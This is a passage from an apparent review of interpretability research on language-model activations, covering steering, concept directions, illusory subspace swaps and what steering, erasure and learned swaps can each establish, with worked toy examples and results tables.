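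Engels and colleagues found that "very early" and "very late" shifted a day towards its neighbours, which suggested that the circle of days might also represent the hour. Gupta and colleagues found that clock times shifted a day by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and that words such as "very rainy" produced similar shifts. The hour that the model predicted for a train barely changed when they moved the activation along the circle, but it changed by one to two hours when they moved the activation along the part of the early-to-late difference that lies outside the circle.

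That result supports the prediction about separable concepts, since any hour can occur on any day and 99.8 per cent of the variation between hours lay outside the weekday plane. Changing the day's position also left the predicted hour almost unchanged, as selective editing requires.

### The cylindrical representation hypothesis

Steering often works on one prompt and fails on another. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute this to overlapping concepts. They keep the assumption that concepts are directions but drop the requirement that independent concepts have perpendicular directions.

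Their argument starts with the difference between two activations for the same prompt, one from an ordinary reply and one from a reply that expresses the target concept. This difference is the axis of the cylinder. Many concepts contribute to it, and the components of their contributions perpendicular to the axis must cancel. A steering vector averaged over many prompts will not lie exactly along the axis for any one of them. The leftover part is perpendicular to the axis, and depending on its direction, it may help bring out the target concept or strengthen competing concepts.

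Gao and colleagues also prove that if concepts outnumber dimensions, one cannot tell from the axis which of these will happen. For example, three unit vectors spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane sum to zero, so strengths of (1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, −1) give exactly the same activation. One therefore cannot tell from the activation whether the first concept rose or the other two fell.

The experiments covered 100 concepts in Gemma 2B and LLaMA-2 7B. The first test used vectors found for individual prompts that made a target reply likely, then tried different positions around the axis. Moving further along the axis made the target more likely on one side of the cylinder and less likely on the other. In a second test, shrinking the perpendicular part of ordinary steering vectors delayed the target concept but kept the text coherent for longer. In a third, prompts with similar axes did not respond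 to steering at similar strengths (correlation −0.034).

The second and third results could also be explained more simply by noise in the difference measured on each prompt. Suppose the concept direction has length 1 and each prompt's difference also contains unrelated variation of length 2. Projecting the true concept direction onto that prompt's axis then leaves only a fifth as much of the concept as the original direction. Removing the perpendicular part would therefore delay the concept by a factor of five, even without a cylinder. Noise would also make similar axes predict similar responses poorly.

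The hypothesis is right that concepts cannot all be perfectly separated if they outnumber the dimensions, because no inner product can make them all perpendicular. But the unavoidable overlaps can be small, as the calculation for 4,096 dimensions showed, so they may not be what makes steering unreliable. The experiments also tried to induce concepts and did not measure whether suppressing one preserved another.

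### When a direction works but the model does not use it

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how an intervention can succeed along a direction that the model does not normally use in its computation. The paper studies subspace swaps, which replace an activation's component along a direction with the same component from another input.

Their toy network turns an input x into the hidden activation (x, 0, x) and computes its output as twice the second coordinate plus the third, which equals x. Only the third coordinate carries x to the output, because the second is always zero and the output doesn't depend on the first. Here the input is 1 and the swapped component comes from an input of 5.

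| What is swapped | Hidden activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third coordinate | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Component along (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Component along (1, −1, 0) | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |
| Everything | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Swapping activations along (1, 1, 0) works as well as swapping the coordinate that carries the signal. The first coordinate differs between the inputs, and the swap transfers that difference to the second coordinate, which can affect the output but is normally constant.

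Deletion can mislead in the same way. Removing the component along (1, 1, 0) from (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1) and reduces the output to zero, as deleting the third coordinate would. Additive steering can mislead even more easily, since adding to the second coordinate changes the output although the network never uses that coordinate.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to, so the right next word is "Mary". They trained a direction so that swapping it would make the model prefer the wrong name. The table shows the percentage by which each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. Above 100 per cent, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

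| Swapped part | Inside an MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without the part ignored by the weights that read it | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Without the ignored part, the direction inside the MLP lost most of its effect, as in the toy network, but the direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect. Makelov and colleagues regard the residual-stream direction as genuine, partly because it fits earlier research on how GPT-2 solves the task.

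In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in the toy network, where rotating the coordinates can make the supposedly illusory direction look like the real one. Calling a direction illusory therefore requires other evidence about how the model works.

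*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) offers a test that doesn't require settling that dispute. It proves that, for small changes, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of swapping the whole activation. The rule is exact in the toy network, where the third coordinate contributes 4, (1, 1, 0) contributes 4 and (1, −1, 0) contributes −4, for a total of 4. One part's effect can therefore exceed the whole effect only if the remaining parts have a combined effect of the opposite sign.

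Such excesses are common. In the sentiment study by Tigges and colleagues, one learned direction scored 109.8 per cent on a scale where copying the whole activation scores 100. Tanyel and Ayvaz traced much of the excess to training that rewards larger effects. In Qwen2.5 0.5B, they trained a direction this way at a point just before the output, and it shifted the answer three times as far as the whole activation did. Training directions to match the effect of the whole activation instead removed most of the excess across 14 models. The larger effect may still be useful for editing, but it is not better evidence that the model stores the concept in that direction.

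### What each kind of intervention can establish

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied steering, erasure and learned swaps to the same concept, whether an answer is correct. They argue that researchers often treat the three as interchangeable evidence, although each method tests something different.

In Qwen2 7B, steering along a probe's direction changed the error rate on TruthfulQA from 61 per cent at one extreme to 52 at the other. A random direction changed it by 0.8 points and a perpendicular one by 0.3. The probe's direction can therefore influence answers, but the test does not show whether the model normally uses it or how many other directions have the same effect.

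After erasure, a probe detected correctness no better than chance in all five models tested. Cho and colleagues conclude that the erased direction is necessary for detection. This conclusion is about the probe, and a model might still answer correctly after the edit. Erasure also doesn't show how many dimensions the concept occupies, because deleting one well-chosen direction is always enough to stop linear probes from detecting a binary label.

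For the learned swaps, Cho and colleagues trained subspaces of 1 to 32 dimensions to reverse whether an answer was classed as correct. The best results came from one to five dimensions, depending on the model. This bounds the number of dimensions sufficient for the swap, though they treat it as a bound on the number that carry the effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz's concerns about training also apply here. The differences between subspace sizes were also small. Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.944 with three dimensions and 0.935 with 32.

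| Intervention | What success shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Changing the direction can change the output | Whether the model normally uses it |
| Erasure, tested with a probe | Linear probes depend on what was deleted | Whether the model's answers depend on it |
| Learned swap | A small subspace is enough to produce the effect | How much of the effect comes from training the subspace |

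A direction may also represent correctness only in the dataset that produced it. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, where guessing gives 0.5. A probe trained on HaluEval itself scored 0.99, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the TruthfulQA one (absolute cosine 0.08). Qiu and colleagues computed SEA's truthfulness edit from HaluEval and tested it on TruthfulQA, so a similar mismatch may help explain why the gains were small.

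Training on several datasets at once improved transfer to a new one. In instruction-tuned models, average scores on unseen datasets rose from 0.39–0.66 to 0.73–0.91. The datasets therefore share some information about correctness, but contrasting the answers in only one dataset is a poor way to find it.
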